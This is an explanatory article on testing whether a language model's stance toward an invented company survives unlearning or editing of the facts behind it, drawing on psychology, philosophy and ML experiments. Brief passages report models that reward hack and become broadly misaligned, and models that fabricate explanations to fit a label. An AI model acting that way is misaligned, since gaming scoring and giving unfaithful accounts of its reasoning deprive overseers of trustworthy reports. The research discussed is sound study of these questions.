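# Testing whether a language model's stance survives the removal or editing of related facts

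## What does it mean to ask whether a stance survives the loss of its facts?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of that text is informative, so a trained model can answer questions about chemistry, history or a particular company's record. The text also contains many opinions, and the model's answers favor some subjects and oppose others. Researchers can change what a trained model treats as true. This lets them remove the facts that support an opinion and check whether the opinion remains, an experiment nobody can run on a person.

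Suppose a model has learned three facts about Halden, an invented chemical company: that it spilled waste into a river, that it hid the spill, and that a regulator fined it. The model also disapproves of Halden, which here means only that there is a pattern in what it writes and picks. When asked whether a town should welcome a Halden plant, it argues against the plant. When Halden and another firm make equal bids for a contract, it picks the other firm. If researchers remove the three facts, so that the model answers questions about the river as if it had never read about the spill, does it still argue against the plant?

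In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) gave models sentences that contained enough information to determine the correct label, such as whether a company had broken a regulation, and changed only the name. The name should not have affected the label, but across 16 models and about 1.9 billion data points, the models tended to favour Western companies and to be biased against defence and pharmaceutical companies. The measure doesn't show why. The bias against these companies could come from scandals the models remember or just from the reputation of the industry. Telling these apart would require removing the models' knowledge of the scandals.

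### Facts, stances and supporting facts

Factual knowledge is any true or false claim about a subject that a model can state or use, as opposed to a judgment that something is good or bad. A model that cannot recite the fine but leaves Halden off a list of firms with clean records is still using its knowledge of the fine. The definition also covers falsehoods that the model has learned as true, since they can influence an opinion just as well.

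A stance is a model's consistent evaluation of a subject, for or against, as shown in its answers and choices. In *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026) drew on 227 papers to sort out the terms that language researchers use for viewpoints. They distinguish stance, which concerns a particular person, policy, event or claim, from ideology, which runs across topics. They also separate stance from emotional tone. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance. *Stance Detection* (2023) cites the opposite case, "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is happy in tone but expresses a negative stance. So if a model's prose about Halden becomes less grim once the spill is removed, that alone shows only a change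 of tone, and the model may still turn down the bid.

The definition of a stance should include a model's choices because its stated answers can mislead. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models consistently rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the same models saw how each had performed and had to choose one, they generally chose the algorithm, even though it had performed worse. A researcher who had only the ratings would have expected the opposite choice.

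Supporting facts are facts that would give a reason for the stance under test. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) summarises a related idea from the psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen, who treated beliefs as the informational foundation of attitudes. A belief in this sense links an object to an attribute, such as "the economy" to "is fragile". Each of the three Halden facts makes a link of this kind. The location of Halden's head office is also a fact about the company, but it gives no reason for the stance. The researcher decides which facts would be reasons for disapproval, and the experiment then tests whether the model's disapproval depends on them. Some words, such as "reckless", cannot be sorted this way because they describe and condemn at once.

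### Whose stance is it?

A model may have learned that the mayor downstream distrusts Halden. This is a fact about the mayor, and a model can learn many such facts without having a stance of its own.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of how a language model can simulate other people's stances and also have its own. Predicting text by many different people requires modelling those people, so a model that can continue a speech by Barack Obama must have learned something about how Obama thinks. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. On this account, the model's own stance is the one the Assistant shows when nobody has asked it to speak for someone else. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), by contrast, a model reads a conversation and predicts one participant's stance,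 so a correct answer of "negative" gives no evidence about the model's own stance.

A model's wording is poor evidence that a stance is its own. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) includes a measure that compares the number of phrases such as "in my view" with the number of phrases such as "research shows", but gives it the least weight because adding "I think" to a sentence is easy.

The experiment requires only that a model's stance be a pattern regular enough to predict new behaviour. It can therefore be run even if a program has no real stances, and researchers who read its outputs as opinions or attitudes are looking at statistical patterns, a criticism recorded in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025). Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether beliefs are regular in this way. In three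 domains, one of them screening patients for kidney disease, they gave a model 16 different requests about each of 500 cases, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which all 16 answers about a case depend on a single hidden number, the degree of belief. For highly capable models, the number inferred from some answers ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

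Those beliefs were about yes-or-no matters, not approval or disapproval, but the same standard applies. If one degree of disapproval predicts both what a model writes about the plant and which bid it picks, "stance" is a useful word for it. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to one conversation, or to a persona. They found that beliefs shift while a model reasons, so a Halden experiment should compare fresh conversations with each other.

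### How a model holds what it has learned

A model stores what it learned in numerical weights, often billions of them. To respond to a text, it converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the actual continuations of real texts more probable. No step in this procedure stores a sentence about Halden as a separate record.

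Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a model with a database, where one can find a record and delete it. Training turns documents into patterns across a model's weights, and nobody can cleanly pick out and delete one piece of information from them. A developer can train a new model without the unwanted documents, at great expense, but this doesn't remove whatever the model can work out from the remaining ones.

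The weights have some structure. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that one component of the standard design works rather like a lookup table, in which a "key" responds to a pattern in the text and a "value" makes certain continuations more likely. This gives researchers particular weights to target, but those weights may not be specific to Halden. A later survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), reports the hypothesis that several unrelated facts can share the same keys. The weights also aren't labelled as facts or opinions. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that what people see as one coherent capability or propensity is not a separate module, but is spread across the weights in whatever way was useful for prediction. If that is right, the model's disapproval of Halden isn't stored separately either.

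A fact can seem lost because the model no longer answers questions about it correctly, even though some effect of the training remains. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained facts into a model one after another, and some of the earlier ones faded so far that the model answered no test question about them correctly. Yet where the training had repeated the same statements, these facts kept about 69% of the gain in log-probability (a measure of how likely the model finds the sentence) from the original training. Most of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a related difference between learning and retrieval. Models given identical training on the same new facts differed in how well they retrieved them, depending on what kinds of request they had practised before.

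A model that answers "I don't know" about the river may have lost the fact that the spill happened, or it may still store that fact but be unable to retrieve it. In the second case, the fact could still influence the model's disapproval, so losing a fact should not be defined as merely failing to answer a question about it.

### Removing, replacing, contradicting

Researchers can intervene on the Halden facts in three ways. Unlearning changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned them. Replacement changes the model so that it states or uses a different fact, such as that Halden sent its waste to a licensed treatment plant. The third way, which takes the least work, leaves the weights alone and puts the contrary fact in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

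Models hold a fact less firmly when it comes from a prompt than when they are trained on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models specially trained to adopt facts from their prompt abandoned them under push-back more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. The interventions also test different things. Unlearning only removes the spill, whereas a replacement can also give the model a reason to favour Halden. Disapproval that disappears after a replacement might well have survived unlearning.

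### Why anyone would want to know

Some of the interest in this question comes from training models on a particular person's writing. A model trained on an angry columnist might pick up the anger but learn little about the river. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from one belief about the self, such as being incapable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. On kinds of question outside the training, the models then chose the reply expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a starting point of about 17%. These beliefs concern the self rather than an outside subject like Halden. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer, reporting that assistants absorbed preferences that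 story characters showed only through body language, such as a dislike of spreadsheet tasks. Models can evidently pick up attitudes without stated reasons, but these studies don't show whether an attitude learned together with its reasons can survive their removal.

Another reason to run the test is that a model's explanation of its stance may not be accurate. A model asked why it disapproves of Halden will probably cite the spill, but that is weak evidence that its disapproval depends on the spill. The experiments in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) changed the labels attached to material that models were judging, and the models frequently produced explanations to fit the label (the study covered only summarisation and reported no confidence intervals). People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one case from *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), they all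 rejected an excuse involving a toll booth and a stolen car, but most of the people found the excuse irrelevant to the duty in question, while the models reacted to the theft. According to the paper, even these are only expressed reasons, not the internal causes of the verdict. Removing the cited fact and checking whether the stance changes tests the explanation without relying on the model's own account.

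Suppose the spill was a rumour and a developer corrects the model. A result in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the model will then treat Halden's bid fairly. Models that learn in training to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, can start to misbehave far more broadly. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 generated documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model endorsed this view under questioning and in debate. When they then trained it to reward hack, it still became broadly misaligned. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. The model's professed belief had changed, but the old association still affected what it learned next. The documents taught an evaluation as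 much as a fact, so the result is only analogous to the Halden case.

### Dependence is not justification

"The model disapproves of Halden because of the spill" can mean that the stance changes when the fact does, which is causal dependence, or that the spill is a good reason to disapprove, which is justification. The experiment measures only causal dependence.

Philosophers have studied this question for human beliefs under the name of the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it, as opposed to a good reason the person merely has. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists several rival accounts. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason roughly if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief if they lose the reason, which is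 very nearly what the Halden experiment tests.

Whether a stance depends on a fact is a separate question from whether the fact justifies it. In a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a superstitious lawyer believes a client is innocent because the cards indicate it. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that does show the client is innocent, but the crime is so horrible that the argument alone could never have persuaded him. He would still hold the belief without the argument, even though the argument is a good reason for it, so a stance that survives is not necessarily irrational. (Lehrer thought the lawyer's belief was justified; Alvin Goldman did not.) A stance that collapses was not necessarily well founded either. A model might disapprove of Halden because a villain in some novel has the same name, and stop disapproving when the novel is removed, although the shared name was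 never a good reason to disapprove.

Even as a test of causes, removing something can miss a cause when there is a backup. The philosopher Kevin McCain, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, holds roughly that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, setting aside any redundant causes. A table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle may stand on the four or on the fifth, so if it still stands after someone saws off the four, that doesn't show they bore no weight. Similarly, if the model also distrusts chemical companies in general, its stance on Halden could survive the loss of facts about Halden even if those facts had helped support it.

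## Why might an opinion outlast the facts behind it?

Psychologists have studied this question in people and proposed two accounts of how a judgement relates to the facts behind it. In the memory-based account, people asked for an opinion recall whatever facts they can, weigh the good against the bad and form a judgement on the spot. In the on-line account, people judge each fact as they meet it, update a running total and store that total, so their opinion can remain after they forget the facts. Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, argued that people do both, depending on the task.

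The two accounts lead to different predictions about a newspaper reader who learns of Halden's spill, the cover-up and the fine, and a year later has forgotten all three. If her judgement is memory-based, her disapproval should fade, or change to match whatever she still remembers, such as Halden's gift to the local hospital. If she judged on-line, her disapproval should stay roughly the same, because the facts shaped it when she read them. She may still offer reasons if asked, but she will be looking for facts that fit an opinion she already holds.

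### Voters who forget the policies

In *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, Lodge, McGraw and Stroh (1989) gave 422 adults on Long Island a brochure about an invented Republican congressman. It listed 40 policy positions, 30 typical of Republicans and 10 typical of Democrats. About a quarter of the participants rated how easy each statement was to read, a task meant to stop them forming an impression. The rest rated how much they liked each position and tried to form an overall judgement of him. Everyone then took a vocabulary test to clear their short-term memory, evaluated the congressman and recalled what they could from the brochure. The judgement people formed while reading best predicted their evaluation, and the mix of positions they could recall did not determine it.

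In *The Responsive Voter* (Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau, 1995), participants rated a long list of policies, then read a one-page fact sheet about two invented candidates for Congress. Interviewers phoned them between 1 and 31 days later and reached 211 of the original 356. About 54% could not recall any issue that either candidate had addressed. Most of those who had rated the candidates on the first day still liked or disliked the same ones.

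The researchers then predicted each person's final evaluation of a candidate from their party, their earlier ratings of the policies on the candidate's sheet and their ratings of the policies they could still recall. With every variable on a scale from 0 to 1, the earlier ratings had coefficients of 0.38 for the Democrat and 0.30 for the Republican. The ratings of recalled policies had coefficients of 0.15 and 0.06, neither significant at the 5% level. There was also marginal evidence that people's opinions of the Democrat influenced their memory, as they tended to remember facts that suited those opinions.

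The stability result is weaker than it looks, because the people who rated the candidates on the first day also answered more than 50 questions about them and said how they would vote. Some may simply have remembered their answers. The regression doesn't have this problem, because it included people who gave their first evaluation over the phone.

Some psychologists think that recall tests miss memories that still affect judgement. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, compared the usual test, which asks people to repeat the original information, with a measure based on what they generated themselves. Only the second showed a link between memory and judgement. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* likewise argues that the link appears only with more comprehensive memory measures than those Hastie and Park used. In *Evaluative Conditioning as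 Memory-Based Judgment*, a formal model of memory for episodes accounts for several findings about learned likes and dislikes without assuming a separately stored total. If these critics are right, an opinion that seems independent of the facts may still depend on facts that the test failed to bring out. The same could be true of a language model that answers "I don't know" about the river.

### Dislikes without memories

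People with amnesia provide a harder test, because they forget far more than an ordinary voter does. Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, studied patients with a severe memory disorder linked to heavy drinking. The patients saw photographs of two men, with invented biographies that presented one as a "good guy" and the other as a "bad guy". About 20 days later, they recalled almost nothing from the biographies, yet 78% preferred the good guy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

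Their ratings of the two men were less extreme than those of people without the disorder. They may have formed weaker impressions to begin with, or remembering the biography may strengthen an opinion each time a person gives it. If the second explanation is right, a stance can partly survive losing the facts, because some of its strength comes from the running total and the rest from the remembered facts.

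*Remembering and voting* (Coronel, Duff and colleagues, 2012) came closest to the Halden question. The researchers surveyed four amnesic patients on their political views, then showed them photographs of invented candidates linked to positions on political issues, chosen so that one candidate always matched the patient's views better. After a distracting task, the patients could not remember the candidates' positions but consistently voted for the one who agreed with them. In *Voting without Remembering* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014), Coronel suggests that the patients kept their emotional responses to the candidates in a form of memory that people cannot consciously recall or put into words.

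The best-known amnesia study on feelings has limited relevance to opinions because it measured mood. For *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (Feinstein, Duff and Tranel, 2010), researchers showed sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another to five patients with damage to the hippocampus, which Medical Xpress (2010) describes as critical for moving short-term memories into long-term storage. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, the patients remembered little or nothing of the clips five to ten minutes later, but the emotion lasted for 20 to 30 minutes. A later study found a similar effect in people with Alzheimer's disease. Discover's *The memory fades, the emotion remains* reports that all four patients who could recall no details of the sad films still felt sad after the memory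 test, and three did half an hour later. In both studies a mood outlasted the memory of its cause, but someone can feel sad for forgotten reasons without forming a negative opinion of anything in particular.

After choosing between two things they had rated equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. This shift seems to depend on remembering the choice, although a 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues reported it in amnesic patients even for choices they had forgotten. Noisy ratings can produce the same shift even if choosing changes nothing. Someone who gives Greece and Portugal the same score and then picks Greece probably liked Greece slightly more all along, and a second rating will tend to reveal this. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) added a control in which people gave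 both ratings before they chose. In 12 patients with memory impairment, the shift for forgotten choices was no larger than in the control, and only choices the patients remembered had changed their preferences.

This shows how an attitude can seem to survive forgetting when it existed before the experiment. A model's general distrust of chemical companies might be one such attitude. The finding doesn't overturn the "good guy" result, since those preferences came from biographies and not from the patients' own choices.

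### When people remember the evidence but learn it was false

Opinions can also persist when people still remember the facts but have been told that they are untrue. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), participants read case histories suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. They tended to go on believing in the link even after learning that the cases were fictitious. Thorson (2016) called a similar effect in politics "belief echoes", in which false information about a candidate continues to affect attitudes after a correction, even among people who accept the correction.

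These results are stronger evidence about contradicting a fact than about removing it. Participants in the firefighter study still remembered the cases, and they could also have thought of an explanation that seemed sensible without them, such as that bold people act quickly in a fire. A model that has learned about the spill might likewise have learned claims that follow from it, such as that Halden's managers are careless. Deleting the fact about the spill would leave those claims in place, and they are also reasons to disapprove of Halden.

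### Why a model's stance might survive

Training text often contains opinions without reasons. A forum post may call Halden a disgrace and never mention the river. A model trained on many such posts could learn to disapprove of Halden without learning about the spill, much as the models trained on brief first-person reactions picked up a belief that those reactions almost never stated. Removing the facts about the spill would then leave the stance unchanged. This result would match what the on-line account predicts, even though those facts never contributed to the disapproval.

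An evaluation also bears on many more questions than a single fact does. The size of Halden's fine helps a model predict the next word in a news report about the fine and in few other places. Disapproval of Halden helps with letters to the council, product reviews, comparisons of bids and jokes about the company. Training can therefore strengthen the evaluation more often and in more varied settings, so an intervention that targets questions about the fine might leave most of the evaluation intact. Both arguments are inferences from how training works. Evidence for the second comes from an experiment that tried to store facts and preferences in the same way and compared what could be retrieved.

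### Storing an experience as a fixed push

In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) used activation steering to carry something a user had said in one conversation into a later one, working with two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations, which changes the output without changing the model's weights.

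Suppose a user says "I can't stand jazz music" and then asks to discover some new music. Jumle ran the request twice, once after the remark about jazz and once after a reference text, or with nothing before it. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first and averaging over the words of the request gives a single shift:

shift = average of (activations with the remark − activations with the reference)

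The system stores this shift under a numerical summary of the situation, here a request for music. When a later conversation resembles that situation closely enough, the system multiplies the shift by a chosen strength and adds it at three late layers, though the remark itself is no longer in the model's input.

Jumle explains what such a memory can hold in terms of averaging. While the remark is in the prompt, a mechanism called attention draws on it afresh for every question, so its effect can vary. We can write that effect as c + v(q), where c is the same for every question and v(q) depends on the question q. The stored shift is an average over questions and can't be recomputed for a new one. Averaging keeps c, while the v(q) terms largely cancel.

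"I'm vegetarian" pushes the answer to almost any question about food in the same direction, so a constant push should help. "My dog's name is Pepper" matters only where a sentence calls for the dog's name. Averaging keeps the word "Pepper" but loses the step that determines where it belongs. This account therefore predicts that broad leanings will survive and specific facts won't, until the push on every word is strong enough to garble the reply.

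Jumle registered the predictions before running the test on 41 items. The stored facts failed, as predicted. When a task required a fact but didn't explicitly request it, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister, the 2B model used the fact correctly in a coherent reply at most 15% of the time, and the 9B model at most 12%. With the fact in the prompt, they did so 96% and 98% of the time. Doubling the strength mostly made the models repeat themselves. When asked for the dog's name, a model would typically reply "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The stored facts didn't help with yes-or-no questions either, which the models answered no better than chance.

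Leanings did somewhat better. A language model judge scored each coherent reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user, −1 if they went against the user, and 0 otherwise. At the standard strength, the stored leanings raised the average score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the remark was in the prompt. At double strength, the judge called 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's incoherent, and the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. For the registered claim to pass, the score had to rise at both strengths and differ clearly from every control, so the claim failed on both models.

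Jumle later had other models judge the same replies. The claim passed under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, with gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at double strength. But it failed under each judge alone, and one judge had also failed a basic check by crediting replies with using names they didn't contain. There is real evidence that leanings transfer, but it is thin and uneven, with clear effects for "vegetarian" and "early riser" and none for "celiac" or "has young kids". Several of these "leanings" are facts about the user's life, so the category only roughly matches a stance.

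The eight dislikes are a closer match, but the direction of the stored shift's effect depended on the reference text. When the reference was the opposite remark ("I'm a huge jazz fan"), the shift moved replies away from the disliked thing, by 0.23 and 0.25. It moved them the wrong way, towards the disliked thing, by 0.38 and 0.37 when the reference was a set of similar remarks about rock, classical and other music, and by 0.25 and 0.31 when there was no reference text. When a user who could not stand jazz asked what to play while cooking, the larger model recommended Miles Davis.

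Jumle attributes this to what the subtraction removes. "I can't stand jazz" and "I'm a huge jazz fan" share a topic, so subtracting one from the other removes jazz and leaves the attitude. Subtracting "I can't stand rock" instead leaves jazz, because the attitude is what the two statements share. With no subtraction, both remain, but the topic dominates because models represent negation weakly. Stored likes did not have this problem, because the topic and the attitude push in the same direction. In a test on Halden, a model could lose the fact of the spill and keep a strong association with the company that is no longer negative. Checking only whether the model still reacts to the company's name would miss this change.

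The results fit the idea that a broad evaluation can survive in cruder storage than a fact needs, but they don't show that unlearning would leave a stance behind. Jumle's models held a user's preferences in added activations, whereas unlearning concerns a model's own stance, which is stored in its weights, and weights can store facts well. Jumle also presents the fixed-average account as an interpretation that fits the results, not a proof.

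### Learning a manner without the details

The results are less clear when the weights are trained on one person's words. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures. For 100 of them, they trained a separate add-on to the model Qwen3-8B on about 1,375 of that person's questions and answers. They compared these versions with the original model, which was given only the person's name.

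A judge model inferred personality traits, such as extraversion, from the answers. The match with the real person's traits rose from 74.8% to 77.8%, but the share of answers contradicting known facts about the person also rose, from 14.7% to 16.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that this training captures a person's communication style but not their knowledge.

The paper's own figures complicate that conclusion, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the interviews also rose, from 74.4% to 79.0%. The add-ons had evidently picked up some facts, which the models could identify in a list, but their free writing was not reliably consistent with those facts. A single add-on trained on all 1,000 people did worse than the original model on both personality (61.4%) and contradictions (18.2%), so training doesn't always capture manner better than fact. Personality is also different from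 stance, since a model could match a columnist's extraversion perfectly without taking any stance on Halden.

### Where the comparison with people fails

The amnesia results depend on the brain having more than one kind of memory. In Todorov and Olson's *Robust learning of affective trait associations with faces*, participants saw faces paired with descriptions of good or bad behaviour. A patient with damage to the hippocampus later judged the faces much as healthy people did. Two patients whose damage extended into the left amygdala and temporal pole showed little sign of having learned anything about the faces. The learned evaluations survived where the damage spared the regions that support them. Nobody has shown that a language model keeps its evaluations in a separate place that unlearning would spare.

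The timing also differs. Coronel's patients could not form lasting conscious memories of the candidates' positions, so their preferences developed without such memories. A model holds the fact of the spill and its disapproval in the same weights throughout training, and each may have shaped how the other is stored. Removing the fact after training means editing weights that also hold the disapproval.

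People also seem to keep a running total mainly when they are trying to form an impression, which is why the 1989 experiment had some participants rate readability instead. A model in training only has to predict text, which sounds closer to rating readability than to judging a candidate. But predicting a hostile editorial about Halden requires anticipating the hostility, and learning to do that could also produce something like a running total, though perhaps only of the editorial writer's opinion.

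Finally, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that lists facts about Halden and then weighs them makes a memory-based judgement, whatever its weights contain. So once those facts are removed, the same model could still disapprove of Halden when it has to answer immediately, but not when it can reason first.

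## How is such a test designed, and what would each result show?

A test on Halden has to measure what the model knows about the company separately from how it evaluates the company, and it has to do so both before and after the facts go. No published experiment appears to run the full procedure on a model's own stance, though researchers have used most of its parts for other purposes. The steps are:

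1. List the supporting facts. For Halden these are the spill, the cover-up and the fine.
2. Measure the model's knowledge of these facts and its stance on Halden, in separate conversations so that the knowledge questions don't remind the model of the spill.
3. Remove or change the facts.
4. Confirm the change with questions that the intervention did not use in training.
5. Measure the stance again, with the same questions as before.
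6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a fresh copy of the original model as a matched control. This means applying the same intervention to facts that have no bearing on the stance, such as the address of Halden's head office.
7. Find the neutral point, the score to expect from a model with no reason to favour or oppose Halden. It can come from a reference model, trained in the same way but without the facts, or from asking the same model about a company it has never read about.

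Researchers can easily leave out supporting facts, because a real company's record contains more than three. The model may also have read about an injured worker or an unpaid supplier, and either could sustain its disapproval after its knowledge of the spill is removed. Researchers can ask the original model for reasons to oppose a Halden plant, many times and in many settings, and search the training text if they have it. They will probably still miss some facts, since models can invent reasons to fit a verdict instead of reporting the ones that led to it.

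The questions used to check the removal should test for the facts indirectly. An intervention trained on "When did Halden spill waste into the river?" may teach the model little more than to fail that question. It would be better to ask why the town closed its bathing beach, or which of four companies a regulator once accused of hiding an accident. A model that has lost the facts should do no better on these questions than a model that never had them.

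The control facts should match the removed ones in number, how well the model knew them and how much its recall of them drops. The two sets would still differ in tone, because an address is more neutral than a spill. Deleting three stories of wrongdoing might make the model milder about companies in general, so a further control could delete equally damning facts about an unrelated firm and check whether the model's view of Halden changes.

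### Measuring the stance

Researchers can ask a model to choose between two statements, rate its agreement, write freely, or carry out a task in which one option favours Halden. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after they debated another model or read long texts. The models answered by choosing between a supporting and an opposing statement or by giving a rating from 0 to 100. The researchers also set tasks in which the model's action implied a side, as choosing a vegan restaurant implies a view of veganism.

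After debates, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7% and its behaviour by 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour shifted more than its stated beliefs, by 40.0% compared with 24.9%. A Halden test that measured only stated beliefs or only behaviour could therefore miss a change in stance that the other measure would have shown.

Forced choices are easy to score, but the scores can be distorted. Models tend to prefer certain option labels, such as "A", whatever the option contains. Researchers also often infer the model's choice from the probabilities of its first symbol, and this choice can differ from the answer the model goes on to write. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews both problems and reports that the mismatch grows as models get worse at following instructions. An intervention that weakens instruction-following could therefore change the first-symbol score without changing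 how the model treats Halden. Researchers can reduce these distortions by swapping the order of the options and scoring the full written answer.

The wording of a forced choice also affects the answer. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) had models judge stories and varied the term in the question, for instance asking whether something was "right" instead of "wrong". This changed the judgement in 27% of cases when the models chose a label, but in only 8% when they answered in a free sentence.

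A forced choice also hides indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more. When the models could also answer that the values were equal or that it depended, each did so in between 48% and 100% of comparisons. This matters most after the removal, because a model that no longer disfavors Halden must still pick one of two equal bids, and might pick whichever comes first.

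With the neutral answers left out, the models' stated rankings of the values predicted their choices in concrete dilemmas better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few definite choices remained. A Halden test could therefore allow neutral answers to opinion questions but require a choice in tasks. Researchers still disagree about how forced choice distorts answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which choices looked close to random after corrections for order and labels, and another in which cultural leanings grew stronger once models could answer freely.

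Ratings record how strong a stance is, which a single choice cannot. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used the probabilities a model gave to each rating from 1 to 5, which distinguished a model that split its probability between 1 and 5 from one that favored 3. When the probabilities were unavailable, the study sampled 10 answers instead. It also sampled five free-text answers to each open-ended question, used another model to classify them, and checked a sample of 100 against labels from two human annotators.

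Free text is closer to ordinary use, but it can give a different result from multiple choice. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put questions on ten political topics to ten models, with five repeats in each format. For the seven open-weight models, answers in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6% of cases. The researchers analysed refusals separately, and a Halden test should too, because scoring "I'd rather not comment" as zero would make a model that refuses to answer look neutral.

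Free text can also reveal side effects that simpler measures miss. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten edits to a model's factual knowledge. Its yes-or-no scores on a personality test barely changed, but its free text became more likely to justify harm or deception.

A choice in a task is more convincing if the model has to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose. For Halden, the model could act as a purchasing agent that reads two equal bids, awards the contract and writes the rejection letter.

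Each format needs several wordings of every question and several samples of each wording. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants", the open-weight models changed sides in 16.9% of matched pairs.

### Keeping the spill out of the question

A bad question for this test would be "Should the town welcome a Halden plant, given that Halden once spilled waste into a river?", because it restates the fact that the intervention removed. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that a prompt can bring removed knowledge back even after exact unlearning, which leaves a model as if it had never trained on the material. The answer would then show how the model treats any company when the prompt mentions a spill, and the stance would seem to have survived regardless of what the model had retained about Halden.

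The same question can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that unlearning often leaves models unable to use the removed information even when the prompt contains the right answer. A model with this problem might ignore the reminder about the spill and so seem to have nothing against Halden.

Even a hint in the question can shift a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote questions with opposing premises, such as one that stressed pressure on public services from immigration and one that stressed economic growth. The models' positions differed by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale. In the multiple-choice version, the models rated the premises themselves, so part of that gap may reflect agreement with those statements rather than a change in policy position. Asking about Halden's "environmental record" could have a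 similar effect.

Stance questions should therefore be ones that make sense for any company, such as whether a school should accept Halden's sponsorship or which of two employers a graduate should join.

A model that reasons before answering may mention the spill unprompted, which would show that the fact is still in the model. Researchers can ask the questions with and without reasoning and check whether the written reasoning mentions the river.

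### How much of the stance remains?

Suppose the stance score runs from −1, always against Halden, to 1, always for it. If the test uses pairs of equal bids, a model that picks Halden in 20% of trials scores 2 × 0.20 − 1 = −0.60. The share of the stance that remains after an intervention is

remaining share = (after − neutral) / (before − neutral)

The share is 100% if the stance hasn't moved and 0% if it has reached the neutral point. A negative share means the model now favours Halden relative to neutral, and a share above 100% means its disapproval has grown.

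Say the model scores −0.60 before the intervention and −0.45 after losing the three supporting facts. A copy that lost three irrelevant facts scores −0.57, and an invented company that the model has never read about scores −0.05. Then:

- after removal: (−0.45 + 0.05) / (−0.60 + 0.05) = −0.40 / −0.55 = 73%
- after the matched control: (−0.57 + 0.05) / (−0.60 + 0.05) = −0.52 / −0.55 = 95%

Removing the supporting facts weakened the stance by 27%, and removing the irrelevant ones, the control, weakened it by 5%. If both removals did the same general damage, the difference, about 22% of the original stance, estimates how much depended on the supporting facts.

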